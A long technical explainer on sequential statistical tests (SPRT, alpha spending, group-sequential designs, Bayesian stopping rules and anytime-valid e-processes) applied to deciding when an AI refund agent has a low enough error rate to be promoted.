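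In the coin problem, the score moves by equal steps and can land exactly on its boundaries. The refund agent's score can't, so the theorem supports a weaker conclusion about the shop's test. The theorem compares the SPRT with tests that match its actual error probabilities of 5.03% and 6.0%. The shop was willing to miss 10% of agents at the good rate, so a test that used the whole allowance, such as another SPRT with its lower boundary closer to zero, could be shorter. Pabbaraju and colleagues credit Girshick with exact results from 1946 for yes-or-no data, and a computer can now search for suitable boundaries quickly.

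### Agents between the two rates

At an error rate of about 2.5%, the average change in score is zero, so the score reaches a boundary only by chance. The test still takes an average of 124 reviews, fewer than 153, but about a quarter of runs continue past refund 153, and about one in a hundred lasts until refund 471.

The test always ends. The MIT notes prove that the chance that it lasts beyond n reviews shrinks at least geometrically as n grows. For the 2.5% agent, about a third of the runs still undecided end with every additional 40 refunds.

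Long runs get worse as the error limits get stricter. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated this for several pairs of rates. Their problem, named after Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss, is to find the test whose average length is smallest at the true rate where that average is largest. For hypotheses of 5% and 15%, with equal limits on the two kinds of wrong decision, they compared the SPRT with the best such test at a rate between 8% and 9%:

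| Limit on each wrong decision | Fixed test | SPRT: average | SPRT: 99th percentile | Kiefer–Weiss test: average | Kiefer–Weiss test: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 72 | 269 | 65 | 182 |
| 1% | 181 | 173 | 660 | 134 | 302 |
| 0.1% | 322 | 388 | 1,502 | 246 | 465 |

At the strictest limit shown, the SPRT needs more observations on average than a fixed test, and one run in a hundred needs nearly five times as many. Novikov and colleagues call the 99th-percentile results "catastrophic". The higher average doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which covers only the two hypothesised rates.

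How much this matters to an operator is debatable. Novikov and colleagues also point out that even the best test is about as informative as a coin toss at these in-between rates, and that behaviour at the two hypothesised rates matters more in practice. The shop has said it would accept either decision about a 2.5% agent. But it doesn't know in advance which agents are in the indifference zone, and those agents can take up a lot of its reviewers' time.

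Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT is a simple approach that comes close to solving the Kiefer–Weiss problem, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry explains. The operator picks a third rate between the two, say 2.5%, and runs two one-sided tests at once. One looks for evidence for 2.5% over 5%, and the other for 2.5% over 1%. The shop promotes the agent if the record rules out 5% first and refuses if it rules out 1% first. A middling agent's record provides evidence against both extremes, so it leads to a decision instead of staying between the boundaries.

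### Setting a maximum number of reviews

The shop can also keep the ordinary SPRT and cap its length, which statisticians call truncation. If the shop refuses every agent still undecided at the cap, truncation can only remove promotions. The false-promotion probability therefore cannot rise, but the shop will refuse more fit agents. If it instead promotes undecided agents whose score is above zero, it will also promote some unfit ones that the full test would have refused.

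With refusal at the cap, the refund test behaves as follows:

| Maximum refunds | Probability of false promotion | Probability of missed promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 151 | 4.5% | 16.3% |
| 191 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| 231 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| No maximum | 5.03% | 6.0% |

A cap of 231 looks like the best choice. It meets both of the shop's limits, removes the slight excess over 5% and gives the reviewers a fixed maximum number of reviews. Only about 2% of agents at the good rate reach the cap without a decision. A cap near the size of the fixed test is too low, because the SPRT saves reviews on easy cases by allowing more for hard ones.

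### When neither rate is exactly right

Real agents seldom have an error rate of exactly 1% or 5%. The shop's actual hypotheses are that the rate is at most 1% or at least 5%. Statisticians call such ranges composite hypotheses. Running the SPRT between 1% and 5% still keeps the error limits for both ranges, because agents with exactly those rates are the hardest to judge correctly, as in the fixed test.

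The test's optimality does not extend to agents with other error rates. A very poor agent still leaves quickly: one that gets a fifth of refunds wrong is out after about ten reviews on average. But even an agent that never makes a mistake needs 71 reviews, because the test always scores it against an agent with a 1% error rate.

One remedy is to replace the fixed 1% with the error rate that best fits the record so far, which gives a generalised likelihood ratio. For a flawless record, that rate is zero, and the score passes 2.89 after 57 refunds. However, the shop needs a higher boundary for this test, because choosing the comparison rate after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 5.4% chance of getting its first 57 refunds right, and if it doesn't, it could still earn promotion later.

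The other standard remedy is a mixture likelihood ratio, which averages over many possible good rates with weights the operator chooses in advance. If the shop spread its weights evenly from 0 to 5%, a flawless agent would reach the same boundary after 86 refunds, compared with 71 when the shop commits to a good rate of 1%.

Lai (1997), in *On Optimal Stopping Problems in Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, derived relatively simple tests of both kinds from a single theory of costs and prior beliefs. The theory covers a broad family of distributions that includes yes-or-no data. *Change, dependence, and discovery*, a review of Lai's work by Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), credits it with providing a general framework for testing composite hypotheses. The plain SPRT is probably good enough for the refund agent. The generalised tests are more useful to an operator who expects many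 candidates to perform well above the good rate.

Independence is a more serious assumption. The inequalities behind Wald's boundaries also hold for dependent actions, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry notes, but only if the likelihood ratio accounts for the dependence. Even then, the formulas for average length fail. A shop that adds 0.0412 for each of 50 near-identical refunds overstates its evidence.

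Finally, the SPRT produces a decision but not a good estimate of the error rate. An agent promoted after 71 clean refunds has an observed error rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends that evaluations of language models, which often aim to describe performance, instead continue sampling until the estimate is precise enough. This rule would suit a shop that wanted to forecast its losses from wrong refunds, but it does not by itself limit false promotions.

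### A published test with the hypotheses reversed

The software package *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) already applies the SPRT to AI agents. It uses the test for regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent's prompt, model or tools has made the agent worse. The tester runs the agent repeatedly on the same scenario, marks each run as a pass or a failure, and stops when the log-likelihood ratio crosses a boundary.

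The null hypothesis in this test is that the agent's pass rate is at or above a threshold, and the alternative is that it has dropped by at least a specified amount. Alpha therefore limits the chance that a good agent fails, and beta limits the chance that a bad agent passes. This design is reasonable for a team that mainly wants to avoid blocking good releases, but for promotion the hypotheses should be swapped so that alpha limits the chance that a bad agent passes.

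Suppose the shop used this version with a 99% pass threshold, a drop of four percentage points, and the same 5% alpha and 10% beta. A flawless agent would pass after 55 refunds instead of 71, but an agent with a 5% error rate would pass about 10% of the time. The shop's false-promotion risk would double, while its reported alpha would still be 5%. The shop can correct this by setting AgentAssay's beta to the false-promotion limit and its alpha to the missed-promotion limit.

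The paper uses alpha to mean different things in different tests. Its separate fixed-sample test passes an agent only if a confidence interval for the pass rate lies entirely at or above the threshold. For that test, Bhardwaj's theorem uses alpha to limit the chance of passing an agent whose true pass rate is below the threshold, which is the guarantee a promotion test needs. An operator therefore has to check which mistake alpha limits in each test, even within the same package.

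The sample sizes in the paper's worked example are also wrong. Bhardwaj considers a 90% pass rate that may have fallen to 80%, again with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%. The paper gives an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. Wald's formula gives 54.4 and 53.5, so the test takes about as long to catch a regressed agent as to clear a good one. The paper's formula for a good agent also has a sign error that would make the number of trials negative. The paper gives 109 trials for a fixed-size test, but its own equation gives about 190. A standard one-sided calculation gives about 100, and compared with that the SPRT saves a little under half the trials.

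Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78%, with the SPRT stopping after 22 trials where the fixed test used 100. The SPRT stopped at 22 for every model, scenario and repetition because every agent passed every trial. A run without failures is the fastest way to pass, as with the refund agent's 71 clean refunds, and agents that sometimes fail would need more trials on average. The experiments also didn't include a drop in pass rate, so they provide no evidence about how often AgentAssay would pass a bad agent. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation.

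## Looking at the record repeatedly: optional stopping and alpha spending

The SPRT's boundaries allow for constant checking, but the p-value that a monitoring dashboard is more likely to show does not. In a promotion test, the p-value is the probability that an agent exactly at the intolerable rate would do at least as well as this one has. If the shop fixes the sample size in advance, looks once and promotes when the p-value is below 5%, its false-promotion probability stays below 5%. If it looks every week and promotes the first time the p-value dips below 5%, an unfit agent gets another chance each week to pass by luck. Statisticians call it optional stopping when the decision to stop collecting data depends on the data so far.

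### How fast the false-promotion rate grows

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives figures for two-sided tests on normally distributed data, with looks at equal intervals:

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
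| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The growth slows down because successive looks share most of their data. A one-sided test such as the shop's has slightly lower figures.

The refund agent's errors are rare and counted in whole numbers, so its figures need a separate calculation. A shop might check after every refund and promote the agent as soon as it meets any of the earlier fixed-sample rules: 59 refunds with no errors, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three, and so on. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would then have a 10.6% chance of promotion by refund 153 and a 15.4% chance by refund 311.

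Checking less often lowers the probability of wrongly promoting an agent. For a shop that handles 50 refunds a week and checks weekly, that probability is 6.8% after five weeks, compared with 13.5% for a shop that checks after each of the same 250 refunds. The weekly figure is well below Pocock's 14% because error counts are whole numbers. At 50 refunds even a perfect record has a p-value of 7.7%, so the first look can't promote any agent, and the later looks have actual significance levels between 1.8% and 3.7%. A shop with thousands of refunds a week would lose this protection.

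With unlimited looks, the false-promotion probability tends to 1 for an agent exactly at the intolerable rate. The gap between the agent's actual and expected number of errors keeps fluctuating. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) discusses, these fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. Measured in standard errors, the largest fluctuations grow only like the square root of 2 ln(ln n), which is why the false-promotion probability is only 53% even after 1,000 looks. A 7% agent may never cross the promotion boundary, because its record tends to move away from the boundary as refunds accumulate.

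### Group-sequential designs

Medical researchers faced this problem long before software teams did. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 teams analysed their results while the trial was running, usually every four to six months. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need, so that the whole series has the intended alpha. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. For an overall alpha of 5%, the p-value threshold is 1.58% with five looks and about 1.06% with ten.

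Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five analyses, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was above the method's threshold of 1.58%, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. It was below 5%, so a researcher who ignored the four earlier analyses would have announced a difference.

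O'Brien and Fleming proposed boundaries that start very strict and relax with each look. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the boundary at look k of five as 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from what the null hypothesis predicts. That is 4.56 standard errors at the first look (a p-value of about 0.0005%) and 2.04 at the last (about 4.1%). Stopping early therefore requires an extreme result, while the final test is almost as lenient as a single-look test.

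Several looks raise the maximum sample size but lower the average. In Pocock's calculations for a design with 90% power, five looks increase the maximum by 21% over a fixed-size test, but the average falls by 31% when the treatments differ by the amount the trial was designed to detect. Two looks achieve most of that reduction, and going from five to twenty adds almost nothing. This suggests that a handful of meetings is enough for a permission review.

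### Spending alpha over time

Both designs assume equally spaced looks, but real committees rarely meet that regularly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, with 3,837 patients, planned seven analyses with O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries. At the sixth, the result was 2.82 standard errors, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the monitoring board had met when its members were available, so the number of deaths between meetings varied.

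That experience led Lan and DeMets to the alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the total alpha a design may have used by any point. Let t be the fraction of the planned maximum sample already reviewed. The function is 0 at t = 0 and equals alpha at t = 1. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

Pocock type: alpha × ln(1 + 1.718t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability alpha/2 (1.96 for an alpha of 5%). A simpler family is alpha × t^θ, which spends alpha evenly when θ is 1 and saves more of it for later when θ is larger.

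At each look, the designer sets the boundary so that the chance of a false promotion at that look or any earlier one stays within the spending function's value. Only the function and the planned maximum have to be fixed in advance, so the number and dates of the looks can remain open.

### Five reviews of the refund agent

Suppose a review board meets after every 50 refunds, up to five times, and wants a total alpha of 5%. The usual normal approximation is unsafe here. Under the approximation, 52 refunds without an error count as significant at 5%, but the exact test requires 59. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 6.9% chance of completing 52 refunds without an error. O'Brien and Fleming's first boundary is also unreachable, because a perfect record over 50 refunds is only 1.6 standard errors better than the expected record of an agent with a 5% error rate.

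The exact calculation needs only a short program. It starts with the probability of every possible error count for a 5% agent after 50 refunds and removes the counts that lead to promotion. Then it adds the next 50 refunds to what remains. At each review, it allows the largest number of errors that keeps the total probability of promotion within the spending function:

| Refunds | Pocock type: alpha available | Most errors allowed | Alpha spent | O'Brien–Fleming type: alpha available | Most errors allowed | Alpha spent |
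|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.48% | No promotion | 0% | under 0.01% | No promotion | 0% |
| 100 | 2.62% | 0 | 0.59% | 0.19% | No promotion | 0% |
| 150 | 3.54% | 2 | 2.09% | 1.14% | 1 | 0.41% |
| 200 | 4.32% | 4 | 3.61% | 2.84% | 4 | 2.74% |
| 250 | 5.00% | 6 | 4.95% | 5.00% | 6 | 4.19% |

All the figures are cumulative. Alpha that one review can't use, because allowing one more error would overspend, remains available to the next.

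Each schedule misses only about 1% of agents at the good rate, but the Pocock type promotes them sooner, after an average of 143 refunds instead of 175. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are popular in medicine partly because early patients may not represent later ones, and a shop might have the same worry about its agent's first weeks. Without that worry, and with errors this rare, the stricter O'Brien–Fleming schedule makes little use of the first two meetings.

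If the second meeting were delayed from refund 100 to refund 110, the Pocock-type function would have 2.82% available by then. The board could allow one error instead of none, because an agent with a 5% error rate makes at most one error in 110 refunds only 2.41% of the time. The board should therefore recalculate the error limit whenever a meeting moves.

Free software does this arithmetic. The *gsBinomialExact* function in gsDesign calculates exact binomial probabilities for a design with given boundaries. Silva and Kulldorff's *Sequential* package (2026) accepts any spending pattern and doesn't need group sizes in advance.

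### Stopping early for futility

Under these schedules, an agent cannot be refused before the end of the test. With the Pocock-type schedule, a 5% agent stays under review for an average of 247 refunds. A futility boundary ends the test once promotion has become unlikely. NCSS's *Group-Sequential Analysis for One Proportion* sets such boundaries with a beta-spending function, which divides the allowed chance of a missed promotion among the looks, as alpha spending does for the chance of a false promotion.

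The shop has plenty of beta to spend, since it allows 10% and the schedule uses about 1%. Suppose the board refuses an agent with three or more errors at refund 50, four at 100, five at 150 or six at 200. The results are:

| True error rate | Chance of promotion | Average refunds reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 138 |
| 5% | 4.0% | 94 |

Almost half of the 5% agents leave at the first meeting. The SPRT is still quicker, averaging 105 and 62 refunds, partly because it can stop after any refund. The schedule's advantage is that nobody has to make a decision between meetings.

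The promotion limits in this example are non-binding, which means they keep alpha below 5% even if the board ignores every recommendation to refuse. A designer could instead assume that the board follows those recommendations, and use the alpha this frees up to allow seven errors at refund 250. Alpha would then be 4.5% if the board always followed them, but 7.6% if it always let failing agents continue. Boards make exceptions for promising projects, so non-binding limits are the safer choice for permissions.

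Stopping a test for futility on judgment alone can also lead to wrong decisions. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that naive futility stopping left power far below its 80% target. Stopping this way rarely promotes unfit agents, but it can reject many fit ones after a poor start.

### Extra reviews and a maximum that moves

A spending function allows unplanned looks, so an operator could exploit it by scheduling a look just when the record is favorable. DeMets and Lan report that timing looks in response to the data does little harm with the usual smooth functions, even if the board more than doubles the frequency of its looks after seeing a strong trend. In the worst case they cite, someone deliberately chooses the times to abuse a spending function, which doubles alpha.

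Going past the planned maximum is different, because the spending function has no alpha left. Suppose the agent narrowly fails at refund 250, and the board grants another 50 refunds and promotes the agent if the ordinary p-value is below 5%. That rule allows up to eight errors in 300 refunds. If the board always does this, the Pocock-type schedule's alpha rises from 4.95% to 6.1%, and each further extension raises it more. The shop can plan for a maximum of 300 from the start, but it can't switch to that plan in response to a bad result at 250.

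The board may instead decline to promote an agent that has crossed the boundary, perhaps because it has heard about a security problem that the error count misses. Declining does not raise the chance of a wrongful promotion above alpha. DeMets and Lan describe a way to treat the alpha assigned to earlier looks as unspent and use it to set later boundaries.

### When a fixed schedule suits permissions

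Group-sequential tests fit organisations that already decide in batches. A bank's risk committee may meet monthly, an outside auditor may check a fixed number of cases each quarter, or a vendor trial may have a budget for at most 250 expert reviews. In each case the maximum sample size is known and a person must approve the promotion anyway. An organisation that wants a live dashboard with no end date needs a test that stays valid without a schedule.

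Delayed outcomes are another reason to review refunds in batches. A wrong refund may be discovered only when a customer complains. Pocock's remedy for slow tumour responses was to give every patient the same fixed period, such as three months, before counting the result. The shop could likewise wait 30 days before counting a refund as correct, though the agent will keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

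He also recommended withholding interim results from the doctors taking part, who might lose interest or start favouring the treatment that seemed to be doing better. A staff member who knows that the agent needs only one more error-free week to be promoted could develop similar biases, so it is best if only the board sees the running error count.

### A robot test with a fixed maximum

Robotics researchers face a similar problem to the promotion problem when they test whether a new control policy succeeds more often than an old one. Each trial takes staff time, and many studies run only 10 to 60 trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for pass-or-fail results when the maximum number of trials is fixed.

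STEP spends alpha evenly, so with a maximum of 500 trials per policy, each trial adds 1/500 of the total. Before the experiment, a program goes through the trials in order and finds, for each one, the largest set of results that can count as proof of improvement without exceeding the alpha spent so far. The null hypothesis covers every pair of success rates in which the new policy is no better, so the program checks a grid of the hardest cases. The refund test is simpler because it compares one unknown rate with a fixed 5%.

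On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP needed the first 21 to 23 trials of each to detect the difference, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. When two success rates were 59% and 68% after 100 trials, it reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling such a gap with confidence would require setting the maximum at around 500 trials.

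The largest savings in trials came in simulation, where the team compared two policies on three tasks. STEP used 351 trials per policy in total, while the two other sequential methods used 554 and 561. On the hardest task, where the policies had success rates of 0% and 3%, STEP needed 199 trials and the other methods needed 329 and 403. That result is encouraging for agents with rare errors. On towel folding, however, the other methods were as fast or slightly faster. The paper reports a saving of up to 40% relative to these other sequential methods. Compared with a fixed 500 trials for each task, STEP used about three quarters fewer trials.

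In the same experiments, the researchers also repeated a standard fixed-size test after every trial, and it exceeded the 5% limit. STEP's guarantee depends on trials being independent and drawn from the same distribution, which is easier to achieve with a robot in a laboratory than with a shop's changing customers.

### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the premise of all these corrections. Rouder (2014) quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the agent's possible error rates, and updates it with the record to get a posterior.

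The mathematics behind the claim is sound. For each possible error rate, there is some probability of seeing two errors in 150 refunds. A stopping rule that depends only on the record multiplies all those probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. The posterior is therefore the same whether the shop planned 150 reviews or stopped there because it liked the result. It also seems odd for two boards with identical records to reach different conclusions because one had intended to meet more often.

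Peter Armitage accepted the mathematics at a 1959 meeting but counted it against Bayesian methods. He argued that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data look bad enough for a hypothesis, anyone who doesn't know this will be misled. Error Statistics defends his position on the grounds that the stopping rule is more than a private intention, because it is part of the procedure and changes how often that procedure goes wrong.

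The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the posterior concerns this particular agent and alpha concerns the promotion procedure. Rouder's simulations support the Bayesian side on the first question. He drew true values from the prior, stopped when the evidence looked strong, and found that the posterior odds matched how often the hypotheses were actually true.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that this check works only if the prior describes the cases that actually occur. They repeated Rouder's experiment with true values fixed at plausible points instead of drawn from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the posterior odds were somewhat off. With optional stopping, they overstated the evidence considerably.

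Most priors used in practice are defaults that people choose for convenience. One standard prior for a coin's bias makes a value within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as a value between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would bet at those odds, and most declined. A fully subjective Bayesian, who would bet at the odds their prior implies, can ignore the stopping rule, but optional stopping still makes their conclusions more sensitive to the choice of prior.

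### What a Beta-binomial rule guarantees

The dispute matters in practice for a popular Bayesian promotion rule. Suppose the shop starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a Beta(1, 1) prior. After e errors in n refunds, the posterior is Beta(1 + e, 1 + n − e). The shop updates it after every refund and promotes the agent as soon as the probability that the error rate is below 5% reaches 95%.

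With this prior, the Bayesian rule promotes an agent after 58 refunds with no errors, 92 with one, 123 with two or 152 with three. Each promotion comes one refund earlier than under the naive p-value rule, so the Bayesian rule has almost the same weakness. It promotes an agent with a 5% error rate with probability 11.0% by refund 152, and that probability also tends to 1 as the number of refunds grows without limit.

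If the shop's candidates had error rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the rule would guarantee that at most 5% of the promoted agents were unfit, however often the shop looked at the record. But few teams would submit an agent that gets half its refunds wrong, so real candidates' error rates are likely to cluster much closer to the limit.

Suppose nine in ten candidates have an error rate of 5% and the rest have 1%. By refund 152, the rule promotes 11% of the first group and 95% of the second. About half of the promoted agents are unfit, even though the dashboard showed each one as at least 95% likely to be fit.

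A prior based on the shop's past candidates would correct this if new candidates resembled them. Otherwise the shop can keep the posterior as a description of the agent and use exact boundaries to decide on promotion. A Bayesian measure can also control alpha directly when the null hypothesis is a single rate, such as exactly 5%. De Heide and Grünwald note that in this case a threshold on the Bayes factor (the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two hypotheses) limits false positives under any stopping rule. The uniform prior loses this protection because it averages the null hypothesis over every rate from 5% to 100%, and an agent with a true rate of 5% easily looks better than that average.

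## Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

A shop that wants a live dashboard with no end date can use a test based on betting. An imaginary sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis "this agent is unfit". Before the reviewer checks each refund, the sceptic stakes part of the money on the refund being right. The odds are set so that nobody can expect to profit if the agent is unfit. If the sceptic still turns £1 into £20, either the hypothesis is false or the sceptic has been very lucky.

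Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid because their error limits hold whenever the shop stops, even if it decides when to stop after looking at the record. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theory, in which the gambler's wealth measures the evidence.

### How the bets work

Each £1 staked on a refund returns £1/0.95 (about £1.05) if the refund is right and nothing if it is wrong. On average, the bet breaks even if the agent's error rate is 5% and loses money if the rate is higher. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) uses the same betting game to test cancer treatments, with a patient's response in place of a correct refund.

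If the sceptic stakes a share s of the current wealth and keeps the rest, then

wealth after a correct refund = wealth × (1 − s + s/0.95)

wealth after a wrong refund = wealth × (1 − s).

A sceptic who expects an error rate of 1% should stake (0.99 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 80%, of their wealth each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. This is the Kelly bet, named after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. With this stake, each correct refund multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and each wrong one by 0.2.

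Those are the same factors as in the SPRT's likelihood ratio, so the sceptic's wealth equals that ratio. The betting version is useful because its proof covers more situations and because the sceptic can change the stake along the way.

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running score, like the sceptic's wealth, whose value at any stopping time is an e-value.

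### Why wealth of 20 justifies promotion

Let q be the chance that the next refund is wrong, given everything that has happened so far. The sceptic's wealth changes on average by a factor of

(1 − q) × 0.99/0.95 + q × 0.01/0.05.

This equals 1 at q = 5% and falls as q rises, so if q is at least 5% at every step, the sceptic's wealth never grows on average.

Suppose the shop stops when the wealth first reaches 20, or at refund n if that comes sooner. The expected wealth then is at most 1, because no bet could have raised it on average. It is also at least 20 times the probability P that the wealth reached 20, because wealth is never negative. So 20 × P ≤ 1, and P is at most 5%. This holds for every n, so the chance that an unfit agent ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%.

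The same argument works for any alpha if the shop promotes when the wealth reaches 1/alpha. The result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in his 1939 thesis.

An agent that makes no errors reaches a wealth of 20 after 73 refunds. If the shop wants an alpha of 1%, the agent's wealth must reach 100, which takes 112 refunds. An error divides the wealth by five, so an agent with one error also needs 112 clean refunds to reach 20.

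For an agent with independent errors and a rate of exactly 5%, the true chance that the test statistic ever reaches 20 is 4.93%, so the inequality's bound of 1 in 20 is nearly exact here. The small gap comes from overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) adjusts the test statistic to remove the gap, but the shop would gain little from this.

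### What the proof assumes

The proof doesn't require independent errors or a constant error rate. The chance of promotion stays at or below 5% even if an agent's chance of error varies between 5% and 15% and one mistake makes the next more likely.

The test requires the chance of error to be at least 5% at every step, given the past, and near-identical refunds can break that condition. Suppose refunds arrive in batches of 50, each batch depends on a single returns policy, and the agent misreads 5% of policies. Its long-run error rate is 5%, but once it gets the first refund in a batch right, it is certain to get the other 49 right, so the sceptic wins those bets without risk. The agent needs to read only two policies correctly to complete 73 clean refunds, so it has a 90% chance of promotion at that point. The shop can prevent this by allowing one bet per batch, though a flawless agent would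 then need 73 batches to be promoted.

An easy week can cause a similar problem. An agent that makes almost no errors on simple orders but many on international ones may have an average error rate of 5%, yet be promoted during a run of simple orders. Strictly, a wealth of 20 is evidence only that the chance of error was below 5% at some point in the record.

### What changes without a lower boundary

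The SPRT promotes a flawless agent after 71 refunds, two sooner than the betting test, and the difference is the same for agents with one to four errors. The SPRT's upper boundary can be 18 instead of 20 because the test also has a lower boundary, at which it refuses agents. An unfit agent refused early can't be promoted later after a lucky run. The betting test has no lower boundary, so its upper boundary has to account for these recoveries.

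In return, every agent at the good rate eventually earns promotion, whereas the SPRT refuses 6% of them. Some have to wait a long time:

| Refunds reviewed | Chance that a 1% agent has earned promotion | Chance that a 5% agent has |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 48% | 2.4% |
| 113 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 153 | 84% | 4.1% |
| 193 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 233 | 94% | 4.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 4.9% |

The 1% agent waits 122 refunds on average, compared with 105 under the SPRT. The larger drawback is that the test has no rule for giving up on unfit agents, and about 95% of agents with a 5% error rate never reach 20. The shop may give up on an agent at any time, but doing so on a hunch puts no limit on how many fit agents it fails to promote.

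A second gambler can supply that limit by betting against the hypothesis "this agent is fit". If this gambler expects an error rate of 5%, each wrong refund multiplies their wealth by 5 and each correct one by 0.96. The second gambler's wealth is always the reciprocal of the first's. With a beta of 10%, the shop refuses the agent when the second gambler's wealth reaches 10, which is when the first's falls to 0.1. Together, the two gamblers form an SPRT with boundaries of 20 and 0.1 instead of Wald's 18 and 0.105, and both error limits are now strict.

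### Changing the plan midway

A review board using an e-process can add 50 refunds after a narrow failure, because the wealth carries over and the target stays at 20. Under an alpha-spending schedule, adding them would raise alpha. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) recommends e-processes when meetings are irregular or someone may want to extend the study.

Evidence from separate tests can also be combined by multiplication. If the same agent earns a wealth of 4 in one branch of the shop and 5 in another, the product is 20, which is enough for promotion. The shop may decide whether to run the second test based on the result of the first. But it has to include the tests that lost money in the product. An operator who resets the wealth to 1 after each bad start gives an unfit agent another 5% chance of promotion each time.

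The same problem arises when a shop tests several agents. If it tests five and requires each to reach a wealth of 100, the chance of promoting any unfit one is at most 5 × 1%, or 5%. This requirement raises the minimum from 73 clean refunds to 112, which seems a modest increase for protection against repeated attempts.

The sceptic may also vary the stake using the record so far, as long as each bet comes before the result. The choice of stake never affects the limit on false promotions, but it has a large effect on speed:

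| Share staked | Error rate at which this stake is best | Clean refunds needed to reach 20 | Average wait for a 1% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 116 | about 160 |
| 80% | 1% | 73 | 122 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 62 | about 165 |
| 100% | 0% | 59 | No average: 45% never get there |

The bottom row is the rule that requires 59 clean refunds in a single attempt. This rule amounts to betting everything on each refund, so the first error leaves nothing to bet. With a more cautious stake, a flawless agent needs 14 more refunds, but an agent that makes mistakes can recover.

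### The price of flexibility

A test that must stay valid forever reserves some of its alpha for looks that may never happen. If the study has a fixed end, the alpha reserved for later looks is never used, which lowers the test's power, or its chance of promoting a fit agent.

The loss is small for the refund agent. By refund 250, the betting test promotes 94% of agents whose error rate is 1%, compared with about 99% for the Pocock-type spending schedule with five meetings. The betting test also needs fewer reviews on average, 116 instead of 143, because it can promote between meetings.

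Published comparisons show larger losses. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a two-group trial with up to 200 patients per group, response rates of 30% and 45%, and an alpha of 2.5%. Their e-process used about half of that alpha or less. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares alpha spending, the company's own method, with two kinds of anytime-valid test on simulated data from 500 users per group.

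| Simulation | Power of anytime-valid tests | Power of a planned sequential design |
|---|---|---|
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 5 looks | 69% | 87% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 20 looks | 72% | 86% |
| Spotify, 14 to 56 looks | 67–75% | 89–93% |

The gap in power depends heavily on how hard the problem is. When Sokolova and Sokolov changed the response rates to 10% and 30%, both methods had about 98% power or more. With rates of 30% and 40% and five looks, the e-process had 26% power and the planned design had 55%. An operator using the e-process can therefore expect to lose the most power when the good and intolerable rates are close together and the number of reviews is limited.

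Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the researchers look after every pair of patients: the planned design's power falls to 10%, against 75% for the e-process. This looks like a calibration fault, because the boundary was meant to give a 2.5% false-positive rate but gave 4.3%. Looking more often shouldn't by itself remove most of a well-designed test's power, and in Spotify's simulations power barely changed between 14 and 56 looks.

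The planned design's advantage also depends on predicting the sample size correctly. When Spotify's test was planned for 750 users per group and only 500 arrived, its power dropped to between 71% and 83%. When it was planned for 250 and continued to 500, its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 7–8%. An operator who can't predict how many actions an agent will take in the next quarter may reasonably prefer the weaker test.

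Better bets can recover much of the loss if there is a deadline. The Kelly bet is best in the long run, but a gambler near the deadline should bet more when behind and less when ahead. Suppose the sceptic has £19.10 and the shop will review only one more refund. The usual 80% stake can raise that to only £19.90, while a stake of 90% or more can raise it to £20.

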